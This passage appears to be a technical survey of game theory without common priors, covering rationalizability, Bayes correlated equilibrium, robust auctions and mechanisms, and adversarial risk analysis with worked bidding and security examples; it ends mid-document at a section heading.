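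If the analyst does know what each type believes, the ranges can be narrower. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, give the procedure for this case:

1. Start with every action for every type.
2. For each type, consider every possible forecast of the other players' types, the unknown facts and the other players' actions. A forecast must agree with the type's own interim belief about types and facts. It may give positive probability to an action only if that action is still available to the type who would take it.
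3. Remove each action that is not a best response to any such forecast.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more goes.

No common prior is necessary. In the joint project, a firm receives 10 if both invest, and investing costs it 4 or 12. Suppose it is common knowledge that the firms hold these beliefs:

| | Probability that the rival has a low cost |
|---|---|
| **Firm 1 at low cost** | 30 percent |
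| **Firm 1 at high cost** | 60 percent |
| **Firm 2 at either cost** | 90 percent |

These beliefs fail the cross-ratio test, so no common prior fits them. The first round eliminates investing for both high-cost types. In the second, a low-cost firm 1 can expect at most 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 from investing, so it stays out. In the third, a low-cost firm 2 realises that firm 1 will never invest, so it stays out too, even though it is 90 percent sure that firm 1 has a low cost.

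If a low-cost firm 1 instead thought its rival had a low cost with probability 50 percent, it could earn up to 1 by investing. The procedure would then stop after the first round, leaving both actions for both low-cost types. This is the main drawback of rationalizability, which often rules out few actions in games with several equilibria. But the theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz implies that a more precise prediction would depend on details of the players' beliefs that the analyst can't observe.

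The forecasts in step 2 can also link an opponent's action to facts the opponent doesn't know. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely states, X and Y. Player 2 chooses left or right and doesn't care which. Player 1 can take a safe 0.6 or a gamble that pays 1 if player 2 goes left in state X or right in state Y, and nothing otherwise. If player 2's choice is independent of the state, the gamble pays 0.5 on average, so player 1 should play safe. But if player 1 suspects that player 2 somehow tends to go left in X and right in Y, the gamble may be better.

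Ruling out this suspicion because player 2 has no information about the state would make the prediction depend on how the analyst writes the model. Suppose each player has two types instead of one, and player 1 thinks player 2's type matches the state with probability 2/3. Every type still thinks the two states are equally likely, and everyone is certain of this. But if one of player 2's types goes left and the other goes right, the gamble's average payoff is 2/3, which is better than 0.6. Allowing the suspicion from the start gives the same answer in both models. Dekel and colleagues prove that their procedure's predictions always depend only on the players' belief hierarchies about the facts.

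### Allowing for information the analyst cannot see

Sometimes an analyst trusts the prior over payoffs but not the assumptions about what the players have learned. For example, two firms might agree on how common low costs are in their industry, while one has secretly learned its rival's cost.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, describe every outcome that could arise in equilibrium if the players see at least what the model specifies. In a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, as in a correlated equilibrium, every player wants to follow a mediator's private recommendation, but here the mediator also knows the state of the world, θ.

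The mediator does not have to exist. If an action is a player's best choice after each of several signals, it is also best when the player knows only that one of those signals arrived. The analyst can therefore replace any information the players might have with recommendations to do what they would have done anyway.

Let p(θ) be the prior, and let x(θ, a) be the probability that the state is θ and the players take the actions a. The analyst needs values of x that satisfy three conditions:

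- x(θ, a) ≥ 0 for every θ and a;
- Σₐ x(θ, a) = p(θ) for every θ;
- Σ x(θ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0 for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′, where the sum is over θ and a₋ᵢ.

The last condition is *obedience*: a player who receives the recommendation aᵢ cannot gain by choosing another action aᵢ′. If the players already have types, this must hold for each type separately. All the conditions are linear in x, so standard linear programming software can find the highest and lowest expected value of any quantity, such as revenue. Computing a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is generally much harder.

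Suppose it is common knowledge in the joint project that each firm has a low cost with probability 30 percent, independently of the other. If each firm learns only its own cost, neither invests, because even a low-cost firm could expect at most −1 from investing.

Now let the firms have any further information. Both costs are low with probability 0.09. Let x be the probability that both costs are low and both firms invest, and let y be the probability that only firm 1 has a low cost and it invests alone. A low-cost firm gains 6 from a successful project and loses 4 from investing alone, so obedience requires

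6x − 4y ≥ 0

If both firms learn each other's costs, they can invest whenever both costs are low, so x can be as high as 0.09, and y can then be as high as 0.135. The same is true for firm 2, so the chance that one firm invests alone and wastes its money can range from 0 to 27 percent. It reaches 27 percent if a low-cost firm gets an encouraging signal every time its rival's cost is also low and 64 percent of the time when its rival's cost is not low. A firm that gets this signal believes there is a 40 percent chance that its rival has a low cost, which is just enough to justify investing. The prediction that nobody invests therefore depends on the firms learning nothing about each other.

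### How far the revenue of a first-price auction can move

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, apply this approach to the first-price auction. They keep the distribution of values fixed and find the lowest winning bids that any information could produce.

The simplest example has two bidders and an object worth the same amount, v, to both, where v is uniform on [0,1]. The bidders may know anything or nothing about v. If both know v, or neither knows anything about it, competition pushes the price up to what they expect the object to be worth, and the seller's average revenue is 1/2. If one bidder knows v and the other knows nothing, the informed bidder bids v/2, the uninformed one bids at random between 0 and 1/2, and average revenue is 1/3.

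Revenue can fall further, but not to zero, because very low bids would tempt somebody to bid more. Suppose the winning bid is β(v), which rises with v, and each bidder wins half the time. A bidder could replace all their bids below β(v) with β(v) itself. They would pay more in the cases they already won, but would also win the cases they used to lose. This change is unprofitable only if

β(v) ≥ (1/2v) ∫₀ᵛ (x + β(x)) dx

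The smallest function that satisfies this is β(v) = v/3, which gives an average revenue of 1/6. Bergemann and colleagues show that these bids arise when each bidder gets an independent signal and the object's value equals the higher of the two signals. Each bidder then bids a third of their signal.

The bound applies to the whole distribution of winning bids as well as to the average. Whatever the bidders know, the chance that the winning bid is below 0.1 is at most 30 percent. If winning bids this low are more common, the analyst can conclude that the model is wrong about something other than the bidders' information.

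For two independent values that are each uniform on [0,1], the textbook auction, in which each bidder knows only their own value, has an average revenue of 1/3. With other information, the possible revenues are:

| | Lowest revenue | Highest revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **One common value** | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| **Independent values that bidders may not know** | 0.096 | 0.667 |
| **Independent values, each bidder knows their own** | No general formula | 0.500 |

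The 0.096 figure is 5/3 − π/2, from a general formula in the 2016 slides of Bergemann and colleagues. The highest revenue when bidders know their own values has a simpler explanation. As in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's analysis, a bidder with value v can always earn at least v²/4 on average by bidding v/2. Averaged over v, this is 1/12 for each bidder, or 1/6 for both. If the bidder with the higher value always wins, the bidders and seller share a total of 2/3, so the seller gets at most 1/2.

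Information can also change who wins. Suppose each bidder learns the rival's value but not their own. In one equilibrium, each bids half of the rival's value, so the object always goes to the bidder who values it less. The seller's average revenue is still 1/3, so an analyst who looked only at revenue would miss the change.

These ranges are wide, partly because they allow for bidders having information that no real bidder would have. An analyst can narrow them by adding constraints, such as requiring that bidders know their own values. The results still assume a common prior, so revenue may fall outside the range if bidders disagree about how likely high values are.

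### Planning for the worst distribution

Players who don't trust any prior might instead choose the action with the best worst-case payoff. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas developed this idea in *Robust Game Theory* (2006). In their model, players know only a set of possible payoffs, and in a *robust-optimization equilibrium* each player maximises their worst-case expected payoff, given the others' strategies.

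In the duopoly, the worst case is always a low-cost rival, because it produces more than a high-cost one. A low-cost firm therefore produces 10 units, as it would if it were certain of a low-cost rival, and a high-cost firm produces 4. Both outputs are one unit lower than in the equilibrium with even odds. If the odds really are even, this caution benefits both firms, since lower total output raises the price. A low-cost firm earns 130 on average instead of 121.

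Caution has the opposite effect in the joint project. Each firm plans for the worst case, in which its rival has a high cost and doesn't invest, so no firm invests. This is true even if everyone knows that 99 percent of firms have low costs, because the method doesn't use probabilities.

Later authors made the method less extreme. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) varies the amount of uncertainty from none to a maximum and studies how the equilibrium responds. In *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, Loizou (2015) gives the players a set of possible probability distributions, and they prepare for the worst of these. His model includes ordinary games with known payoffs, Bayesian games without private information and robust games as special cases. Players can be risk-averse, in which case they maximise their average payoff over only the worst outcomes.

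The same idea applies to players with private information. If the firms in the duopoly agree only that the probability of a low cost is at most π, a low-cost firm makes 12 − 2π units, which is 11 when π is 50 percent, 10.8 when it is 60 percent and 10 when it is 100 percent. In the joint project, investment can be an equilibrium again if the firms agree that at least 40 percent of firms have low costs.

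A range of probabilities is easier to defend than a single number, but the players still need to know a lot about each other. Loizou assumes that the set of distributions is common knowledge. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (2016) points out that Aghassi and Bertsimas also assume it is common knowledge that everyone prepares for the worst case. The method therefore replaces common knowledge of a prior with common knowledge of a set of distributions and of the players' attitude to uncertainty.

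In the duopoly, a low-cost firm 1 that makes 10 units believes it will earn at least 100, because it expects a low-cost rival to make 10 too. But if firm 2 uses even odds instead of planning for the worst case, it expects firm 1 to make 7 units on average, so at low cost it makes 11.5. Firm 1 then earns only 85, which is less than it thought possible.

### Choosing the rules instead of predicting play

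The designer of an auction or a contract can avoid some of these problems by choosing rules that don't depend on the players' beliefs. The economist Robert Wilson argued for this in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of Trading Processes* (1987). He accepted that traders might have common knowledge of the rules of trade, but not of one another's probability assessments. He thought game theory would become more useful in practice only if theorists repeatedly weakened its common knowledge assumptions. Economists now call this view the Wilson doctrine.

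Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 and 1988 that if bidders' values are correlated, a seller who knows the prior can usually take the bidders' entire expected profit. This is the standard example of what can go wrong when relying on a prior, and Wilson's followers treat it as a warning because no real seller manages it.

Suppose two bidders each value an object at 10 or 20, and each thinks the other's value equals their own with probability 3/4. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 10 never makes a profit. A bidder with value 20 makes 10 if the rival's value is 10, and nothing otherwise, so the expected profit is 2.5.

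The seller can take this 2.5 by making each bidder accept a side bet on the rival's bid before entering the auction. Each bidder receives 1.25 if the rival bids 10, and pays 3.75 if the rival bids 20. The expected cost of the bet is

value 10: −3/4 × 1.25 + 1/4 × 3.75 = 0

value 20: −1/4 × 1.25 + 3/4 × 3.75 = 2.5

Both types are indifferent between taking part and staying out. The bet does not depend on the bidder's own bid, so bidding one's value is still a dominant strategy. The seller's average revenue rises from 13.75 to 16.25, which is the full average value of the object to the bidder who values it more.

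Suppose the bidders think that their values match with probability 74 percent instead of 75. A bidder with value 10 then expects to lose 0.05 on the bet and can't recover it in the auction, so stays away. Both bidders have value 10 in 37 percent of cases, and the seller then sells nothing. An ordinary second-price auction would have raised 10 in each of those cases, adding 3.7 to average revenue, which is more than the 2.5 the bet was supposed to add. If the bidders instead think the probability is 76 percent, those with value 20 expect to lose 0.15 overall and stay away.

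The seller could make the bet slightly more generous by paying each bidder an extra 0.25. This would keep bidders with value 10 in the auction even if the seller overestimated the probability by five points, and would still leave the seller 2 better off than without the bet. But this becomes impractical when the correlation is weak. If values match with probability 51 percent, each bidder has to receive about 120 when the rival bids 10 and pay about 125 when the rival bids 20, for an object worth at most 20. An error of one percentage point then costs a bidder with value 10 about 2.45.

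The bet also separates the two types only by their beliefs, a problem that a larger sweetener cannot solve. A bidder who values the object at 20 but shares the belief of bidders with value 10, that the rival probably has value 10, would expect to break even on the bet and to make 7.5 in the auction. The seller could not take this profit without driving away the bidders with value 10. Models where each value comes with its own belief leave such bidders out.

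### How much a robust rule can achieve

In their 2005 work on robust mechanism design, Bergemann and Morris asked what a designer can achieve without knowing what the players believe about each other. They separated what a player knows about payoffs, called the payoff type, from the player's beliefs, and required the mechanism to work on every type space.

They found that in many settings a designer can do this only by making honesty an ex post equilibrium. These include settings where the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of payoff types, and those where the designer can charge or pay the players any amount. One reason is that the possible type spaces include those where each player is certain of the others' payoff types, as in the proof of Edalat and Hossein Ghorban's theorem. If payments between the players have to balance, a designer can sometimes do this without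 an ex post equilibrium, and rules that depend on the players' beliefs may achieve more.

Requiring an ex post equilibrium can be very restrictive. *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation* (2006), by Philippe Jehiel and colleagues, studies players who each have several separate pieces of information that affect one another's values. It shows that, apart from exceptional cases, the only deterministic rules that meet the requirement choose the same outcome whatever the players know.

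A seller who cares about average revenue can instead look for the auction that raises the most in the worst case. The best choice depends on which equilibria the seller considers possible. With two independent uniform values, a first-price auction raises at least 0.096 in every equilibrium, but a second-price auction can raise nothing, because it has an equilibrium in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. Assuming that bidders never use dominated strategies rules out that equilibrium. *Information-Robust Optimal Auctions* (2022) makes this assumption and finds that worst-case revenue is highest in a second-price auction with a random reserve price, below which the seller won't sell.

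A fixed reserve price is risky because the seller may be wrong about what the bidders know. If two bidders know their own values, which are uniform on [0,1], a reserve price of 0.5 raises average revenue from 0.333 to 0.417. But suppose each bidder can tell only whether their value is above 0.98. Bidders with lower values expect the object to be worth 0.49, so they won't pay 0.5, and the seller sells only 4 percent of the time. Without a reserve price, the seller would always receive at least 0.49.

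## Advising one player instead of solving for all

A bidder in somebody else's auction can't choose the rules, and may not need to work out how everyone will play. In the duopoly, a low-cost firm that expects 9 units from its rival should make 10.5, however it arrived at that forecast. An analyst who advises only this firm, the client, can therefore concentrate on forecasting the rival's output instead of solving for the equilibrium.

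### Forecasting rational opponents

*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) applied this idea to games in general, and the decision analyst Howard Raiffa proposed the same approach. The client gives a probability to each action the others might take, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. These probabilities are the client's own opinion, so nobody else has to share or know them. Kadane and Larkey thought this made some of game theory's usual distinctions unimportant, such as whether there are two players or many, and made the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly more important.

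Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that the approach ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Kadane and Larkey replied, and Harsanyi answered with a rejoinder. Kadane and Larkey's argument relies on the point, which Levi (1998) attributes to them in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, that rational players can use everything they know about each other and still not end up in a Nash equilibrium.

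The first-price auction with two uniform values partly supports each side. Battigalli and Siniscalchi showed that a bidder with value 0.8 who is rational, and expects a rational rival, won't bid more than about 0.62. A client who thinks this bidder might bid 0.75 ignores the information Harsanyi had in mind. But the same assumptions allow many lower bids, so a client who is certain of the equilibrium bid of 0.4 assumes more than rationality. Harsanyi also made a weaker claim, that equilibrium theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they doubt each other's rationality. A client can accept this by treating equilibrium play as one of several ways the rival might behave.

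Roger Myerson raised a different objection in 1991, quoted in full in Wang's *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2011). To forecast the rival's choice, the client imagines being the rival. But the rival's choice depends on a forecast of the client's, so the client needs to know what an intelligent person would expect the client to do, which is the problem the client started with. Myerson concluded that the client would have to solve every player's problem at once instead.

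This is Harsanyi's endless chain of expectations again, and it is a problem for a client who knows only that the rival is intelligent. A client with records of the rival's past bids can forecast from those instead. Most clients have some evidence but not enough to forecast from alone, so they need a way to combine it with reasoning about the rival and to stop the chain at a sensible point.

### Adversarial risk analysis

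Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, advises one player instead of solving the game for all players. The analyst models how the opponents decide and uses that model to assign probabilities to their actions. The steps below follow Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*.

1. **State the client's problem.** List the client's possible actions, the outcomes that could follow, and what each outcome is worth to the client.
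2. **Describe the opponent's problem as the client sees it.** Put probabilities on everything the client doesn't know, including what the opponent wants, what the opponent believes, and how the opponent reasons.
3. **Solve the opponent's problem many times.** Draw a random value for each unknown, find the opponent's best action for that draw, and repeat.
4. **Count the results.** The share of draws that lead to an action is the client's probability for that action.
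5. **Choose the client's action.** Find the one with the highest expected payoff against these probabilities.
6. **Test the doubtful inputs.** Change them and see whether the advice changes.

Let π(a) be the probability of the opponent's action a from step 4. Let p(s | d, a) be the client's probability of outcome s when the client chooses d and the opponent chooses a, and let u be the client's payoff. Step 5 chooses d to maximise

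Σₐ Σₛ u(d, a, s) p(s | d, a) π(a)

The client can usually assess u and p by ordinary methods. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) names π(a) as the hardest part, and steps 2 to 4 produce it. With 1,000 draws, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the analyst shouldn't read much into small differences between actions.

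Rios and Rios Insua warn against an earlier shortcut that makes the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker. If one attack is worth 60 to the attacker and another 40, the shortcut gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. But an attacker who wants the most valuable result would always choose the attack worth 60. In adversarial risk analysis, the client assigns a positive probability to the attack worth 40 only if the client is unsure of these values.

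### A client with a value of $150

*Auctions* works through an example of a first-price auction with two bidders, a client and a rival. The client values a rare book at $150 and thinks the rival's value is uniformly distributed between $0 and $200. The client also thinks the rival will bid some fraction of that value. The client's probability that this fraction is below p is p⁹, so the average fraction is 90 percent.

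A bid of x wins for certain if the rival's value is below x. If the rival's value v is higher than x, the bid wins only if the fraction is below x/v, which has probability (x/v)⁹. Averaging over all the possible values gives the client's chance of winning:

F(x) = (9/8)(x/200) − (1/8)(x/200)⁹

The last term is tiny for bids near $75, so the chance of winning is almost proportional to the bid. The client's expected profit, (150 − x)F(x), is therefore highest at about $75, half the client's value. This bid wins 42 percent of the time and earns $31.64 on average.

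The client doesn't need a precise estimate of the fraction. If the rival always bid exactly half their value, the best bid would still be $75, although it would win 75 percent of the time. The client's attitude to risk matters much more. Ejaz, Joshi and Joe (2019), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, recalculate the example for clients who maximise a power of their profit instead of the profit. The best bid rises to about $100 if the client maximises the square root of profit, and about $136 if the power is 0.1.

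Now suppose the client expects much higher bids. The rival's bid has a triangular distribution from $126 to $180 with its peak at $150, meaning that its density rises in a straight line to the peak and then falls in a straight line. For a bid between $126 and $150, the chance of winning is (x − 126)²/1296. Setting the derivative of (150 − x)(x − 126)² to zero gives

2(150 − x) = x − 126

so the best bid is $142. The textbook prints $141.67, which makes almost no difference to the profit. A similar slip in the overview by Banks and colleagues matters more. In its example the client's value is $175 and the printed answer is $161.67, but the best bid against the stated distribution is about $156, and the printed bid earns about 11 percent less. Calculating the expected profit at a few nearby bids catches mistakes like these.

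If the client thinks the two models of the rival are equally likely, averaging the recommended bids and offering $108.50 would be a mistake, for reasons the table shows.

| Client's bid | Expected profit if the rival bids a fraction of a uniform value | Expected profit if the rival bids $126 to $180 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$75** | $31.64 | $0 | $15.82 |
| **$108.50** | $25.31 | $0 | $12.65 |
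| **$142** | $6.34 | $1.58 | $3.96 |

The client should average the two distributions of the rival's bid and find the best bid against that average. That bid is still about $75, because the client can make almost no money against the high bidder, and preparing for that rival isn't worth giving up the larger profit against the other one. The client should abandon the low bid only if the probability of facing the high bidder is more than about 94 percent, at which point the best bid jumps to about $140.

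### Level-k reasoning

The triangular distribution comes from a model of how the rival thinks. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and a player at any higher level plays the best response to an opponent one level below.

In the textbook's example, the client is at level 2. The client thinks the rival values the book at between $252 and $360, most likely $300, and that the rival expects the client to bid an unknown fraction of an unknown value. The rival's best reply is to bid about half the rival's own value, which gives bids from $126 to $180. This approximation is poor for high values. A rival who values the book at $360 would do best to bid about $163, not $180. Correcting this leaves the client's best bid at about $142, because the client loses to the rival's highest bids with or without the correction.

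*Auctions* recommends that a client think exactly one level higher than the rival, since a client who goes further is preparing for a more sophisticated rival than the one they face. If the rival's level is uncertain, the client can give each level a probability and average the resulting distributions, as before.

Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, tested level-k reasoning on data from auction experiments. They found that it could explain the winner's curse. When an object has the same unknown value to every bidder, the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most, and so pays too much. A level-1 bidder who expects rivals to bid at random overlooks this danger, because beating a random bid gives no information about the object's value. Crawford and Iriberri also used level-k reasoning to explain why people bid above the equilibrium in experiments where they knew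 their own values and those values were drawn from a non-uniform distribution.

Rasooly (2021), in *Going... going... wrong*, argues that the second set of data can't show whether level-k reasoning is better than equilibrium, because the two make almost identical predictions there. In an ordinary first-price auction with uniform values, the predictions are identical. With two bidders, for example, if the level-0 rival's bids are uniform, the level-1 reply is to bid half one's value, which is also the equilibrium bid.

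Rasooly therefore looked for auctions where the predictions differ sharply, and ran an experiment with 84 Oxford students. In one auction, both bidders paid their bids whether or not they won. Values and bids were whole numbers from 0 to 100. A level-1 bidder expects every bid from the rival to be equally likely, so raising a bid by 1 increases the chance of winning by only 1/101. Even for a bidder with value 100, this is worth slightly less than the extra 1 paid. So level-1 bidders bid 0, level-2 bidders bid at most 1, and level-3 bidders bid at most 2. Equilibrium bids rise to about 50.

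The other auction was first-price, and each bid had a 50 percent chance of being cancelled. Level-k theory again predicts bids between 0 and 2 for the low levels, while the equilibrium bid rises to about 25. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) of each theory's predictions. The calculation favours level-k, because Rasooly compared each bid with whichever level from 1 to 3 fitted it best.

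| | Equilibrium | Level-k |
|---|---|---|
| **First-price, whole-number bids** | 15.1 | 21.3 |
| **All-pay, whole-number bids** | 13.3 | 19.8 |
| **First-price, multiples of 5** | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| **All-pay, multiples of 5** | 14.3 | 24.0 |

Other results count against level-k reasoning. Restricting bids to multiples of 5 should make low-level bidders bid about five times as much, but the students' average bids hardly changed. When Rasooly put no limit on the levels, fitting the data typically required levels of 30 to 35, which nobody could plausibly reach. The students' estimated levels were almost unrelated to their levels in a different game that does seem to trigger level-k reasoning. Few students mentioned such reasoning when explaining their bids.

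Equilibrium didn't predict the bids well either. In the first-price auction, students bid about 46 percent of their values on average, while equilibrium predicts about 20 percent. Yet the equilibrium bid would have been good advice for a client. Suppose a client has a value of 100 and faces a rival who always bids 46 percent of their value. When the client's own bid isn't cancelled, the best bid of 27 earns about 57.9 on average, and the equilibrium bid of 25 earns almost exactly the same. A client who expected a level-2 rival and bid 2 would earn about 51.1, 12 percent less. A client should therefore judge a model of the rival by how much they would earn by using it, as well as by how accurately it predicts bids.

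### Mirror equilibrium and a third bidder

A client may instead think that the rivals are looking for an equilibrium. In a *mirror equilibrium*, the client uses its own guesses about each rival's beliefs to work out the equilibrium that rival would find, then makes the best response to the resulting bids. Mirage equilibrium is a different concept, which gives the opponent a shorter belief hierarchy.

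Wang presents this mirroring as an answer to Myerson. Part of the objection still holds, because the client does solve the rivals' problems along with the client's own. But the calculation needs only the client's opinions, so it is always possible. The advice may still be poor if the client misjudges the rivals' beliefs.

Bonnie chose her bid against Clyde this way, and with two bidders the method gives the ordinary equilibrium bid. With three bidders, the client's rivals may be solving different games. Suppose the client thinks rival B believes all three values are uniform on [0,1], while rival C believes they all have distribution function v². By the standard formula, B bids 2/3 of their value and C bids 4/5. If the client has a value of 1 and thinks both rivals' values are really uniform, a bid of x up to 2/3 wins with probability 1.5x × 1.25x, and the best bid is 2/3. Banks and Guo (2021)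 prove in *Uncommon Knowledge in Multiparty Auctions* that the mirror equilibrium has a unique solution if the distributions of values are smooth enough.

The client and B may also disagree about C. A model with independent values and a common prior rules this out, since everyone must then have the same opinion of C. In adversarial risk analysis, the client can hold one opinion of C and assume that B holds another.

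For example, suppose the client has a value of 1, thinks B's value is uniform on [0,1], and thinks C is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 1. B is a level-1 bidder who expects the client's bid to be uniform too. If B thinks C is not a serious competitor, B ignores C and bids half their value, so the client's best bid is 0.50. If B thinks C's bid has cumulative distribution y³, so that C will probably bid high, B maximises (v − x) × x × x³, where v is B's value and x is B's bid. B then bids 4/5 of their value, and the client's best bid is 0.67. The client's opinion of C is the same in both cases, but B's opinion of C changes B's bid and therefore the client's best bid. A client who bid 0.50 when B expected C to bid high would lose about 16 percent of the available profit.

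B has to beat both the client and C, so its chance of winning is the product of its chances of beating each. *Auctions* instead has each rival find the best bid against each opponent separately and submit the larger one. In the example, B would then bid 3/4 of its value rather than 4/5. Banks and Guo correctly treat the higher of the two opposing bids as the one to beat.

The number of distributions the client must assess grows quickly. For three bidders, the version of mirror equilibrium in *Auctions* requires 14 distributions of value: two for the rivals, four for what each rival thinks about the other bidders, and eight for what each rival thinks those bidders think. The table, which follows the overview by Banks and colleagues, shows what the client must assess for a single opponent.

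| How the client thinks the opponent decides | What the client must assess |
|---|---|
| **Without thinking strategically** | The opponent's likely actions, from records or expert opinion |
| **At level 1** | The opponent's payoffs, view of the possible outcomes, and forecast of the client's action |
| **At level 2** | The opponent's payoffs and view of the outcomes, and what the opponent thinks about the client's payoffs, view of the outcomes and forecast of the opponent |
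| **By finding an equilibrium** | The opponent's payoffs and view of the outcomes, and what the opponent thinks the client's are |

### Where to stop

Rios and Rios Insua follow the chain of beliefs until the client has no more information to add. The client then gives a direct opinion or, if they have none, treats every possibility as equally likely. Treating everything as equally likely isn't neutral, so Rios and Rios Insua require a sensitivity test before accepting the result.

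*One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, by Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, gives a numerical example of how much this can matter. The client values an object at 100 and thinks the rival values it at between 60 and 90, most likely 80. The client also thinks the rival expects a low bid, because the rival believes the client underestimates the rival's value by about 50. A rival who values the object at 80 would therefore expect the client to estimate that value at about 30 and bid about 70 percent of the estimate, or 21.

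Rios and colleagues randomly draw the rival's values and beliefs 1,000 times, then recommend that the client bid 30.6. That bid would win almost every time and gives an expected profit of 68.5.

Suppose the client stops one step earlier and assumes the rival thinks every bid up to the client's value is equally likely. The rival's best reply is to bid half its own value, which puts its bid between 30 and 45. The client's best bid is then about 44.3, for an expected profit of about 55. Against this rival, the earlier bid of 30.6 would win less than 1 percent of the time. If the client bids 44.3 but the rival actually expects a low bid, the client overpays and makes 55.7 instead of 68.5.

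The client risks losing about 55 by bidding too low, but only about 13 by bidding too high. A client who considers just these two models should bid 30.6 only if they are more than about 83 percent sure that the rival expects a low bid. A belief about what the rival thinks the client thinks is a weak basis for that much confidence.

In other cases the client can stop early without losing anything. Rios and Rios Insua consider a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft. The government's payoffs, which include the cost of the marshals, are:

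| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Marshals** | 80 | 0 |
| **No marshals** | 100 | 10 |

An attempted hijacking succeeds with probability 10 percent if there are marshals and 80 percent if there aren't. The government's expected payoff from an attempt is 72 with marshals and 28 without. If nobody makes an attempt, its payoff is 80 with marshals and 100 without. Marshals are worthwhile when the probability of an attempt is above 31 percent.

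The government thinks there is an 80 percent chance of facing a more sophisticated type of attacker, whose payoffs and estimates of success it knows only roughly. This attacker would try a hijacking in about 60 percent of draws from the ranges given by Rios and Rios Insua, even if certain that marshals were on board, and would be more likely to try if there might be none. The overall probability of an attempt is therefore at least 48 percent, whatever the attackers believe about the government's plans. Rios and Rios Insua go on to model those beliefs, but the government already knows it should use marshals.

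This suggests doing the sensitivity test before collecting difficult opinions as well as after. The analyst can find the probability at which the client's decision would change, then check whether extreme beliefs held by the opponent could push the probability past that point. If they can't, the analyst doesn't need to ask the client about the opponent's beliefs.

When the opinions do matter, they are hard to elicit. *Auctions* calls the research on eliciting probabilities discouraging, since experts are overconfident, their answers depend on how the analyst frames the question, and they hold opinions that contradict each other. A client is unlikely to do better with beliefs about someone else's beliefs. The book suggests writing down about ten clearly different possibilities for what the rival believes, giving each a probability, and averaging the distributions. A client who can't draw a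 probability distribution may still be able to judge which of these possibilities is more likely.

### How well the advice works

Analysts have applied adversarial risk analysis to piracy, cybersecurity, insider threats and other problems where opponents hide their intentions. Wang applies it to a convoy that must cross a city where insurgents have placed bombs. The commander chooses the whole route in advance and uses a mirror equilibrium to estimate where the bombs are likely to be.

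*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) studies a convoy that can change its route as it learns, and tests its method by simulation on a city grid of 36 intersections joined by 60 roads. Each road has a cost, and each intersection gives a payoff the first time the convoy reaches it. The commander doesn't know these values in advance, but an opponent does, and at every step the opponent can cut the payoff at one neighbouring intersection by 30 percent.

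The commander considers two kinds of opponent. A level-0 opponent cuts the payoff at the best neighbouring intersection. A level-1 opponent expects the commander to avoid that intersection, so it usually cuts the payoff at the second-best. The commander initially considers the two kinds equally likely and updates these probabilities after each step. For example, an unexpectedly low payoff at what looked like the best intersection is evidence of a level-0 opponent.

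The simulation used 100 randomly generated sets of costs and payoffs. The commander earned about 70 on average without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Allowing for an opponent raised the average by about 5 when there was one and lowered it by nearly as much when there wasn't.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated opponent was always one of the two kinds the commander had in mind. The simulation also compares the commander with someone who ignores the opponent, rather than with someone who follows equilibrium advice. The overview by Banks, Gallego and colleagues makes that second comparison, citing examples from Ekin and colleagues (2019) in which adversarial risk analysis is more robust than Nash equilibrium. It attributes the difference to Nash equilibrium using a single estimate of the opponent's payoffs and beliefs, while adversarial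 risk analysis allows for uncertainty about them. But a Bayes-Nash equilibrium can also allow for that uncertainty, by giving the opponent several types, so this is more a reason to avoid false precision than to avoid equilibrium.

In the convoy results, the gain from expecting a real opponent is about equal to the loss from expecting an imaginary one. A commander who must assume either that there is an opponent or that there is none should therefore assume one only if an opponent is more likely than not. The results also suggest that it would be better to give "no opponent" its own probability, alongside the two kinds of opponent, so that the commander could learn from the payoffs whether anyone was interfering.

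## Learning the distribution of types from repeated play

Economists often justify a common prior by arguing that players who play the same kind of game enough times should all learn the same distribution of types from their shared experience. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace a strong version of this argument to Leonard Savage. A person who updates by Bayes' rule and doesn't rule out the truth at the start will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative, so two such people who see the same evidence should end up agreeing.

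The argument works well when players see everyone's type after each round. Suppose two firms are estimating the share of low-cost firms in their industry. One starts at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent, and each gives its initial estimate as much weight as ten observations. If half the costs they see are low, their estimates move to 54 and 46 percent after 100 observations, and to 50.4 and 49.6 percent after 1,000.

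Firms rarely publish their costs, however. A rival may see only what they did, or only its own profit.

### Two suppliers who never agree

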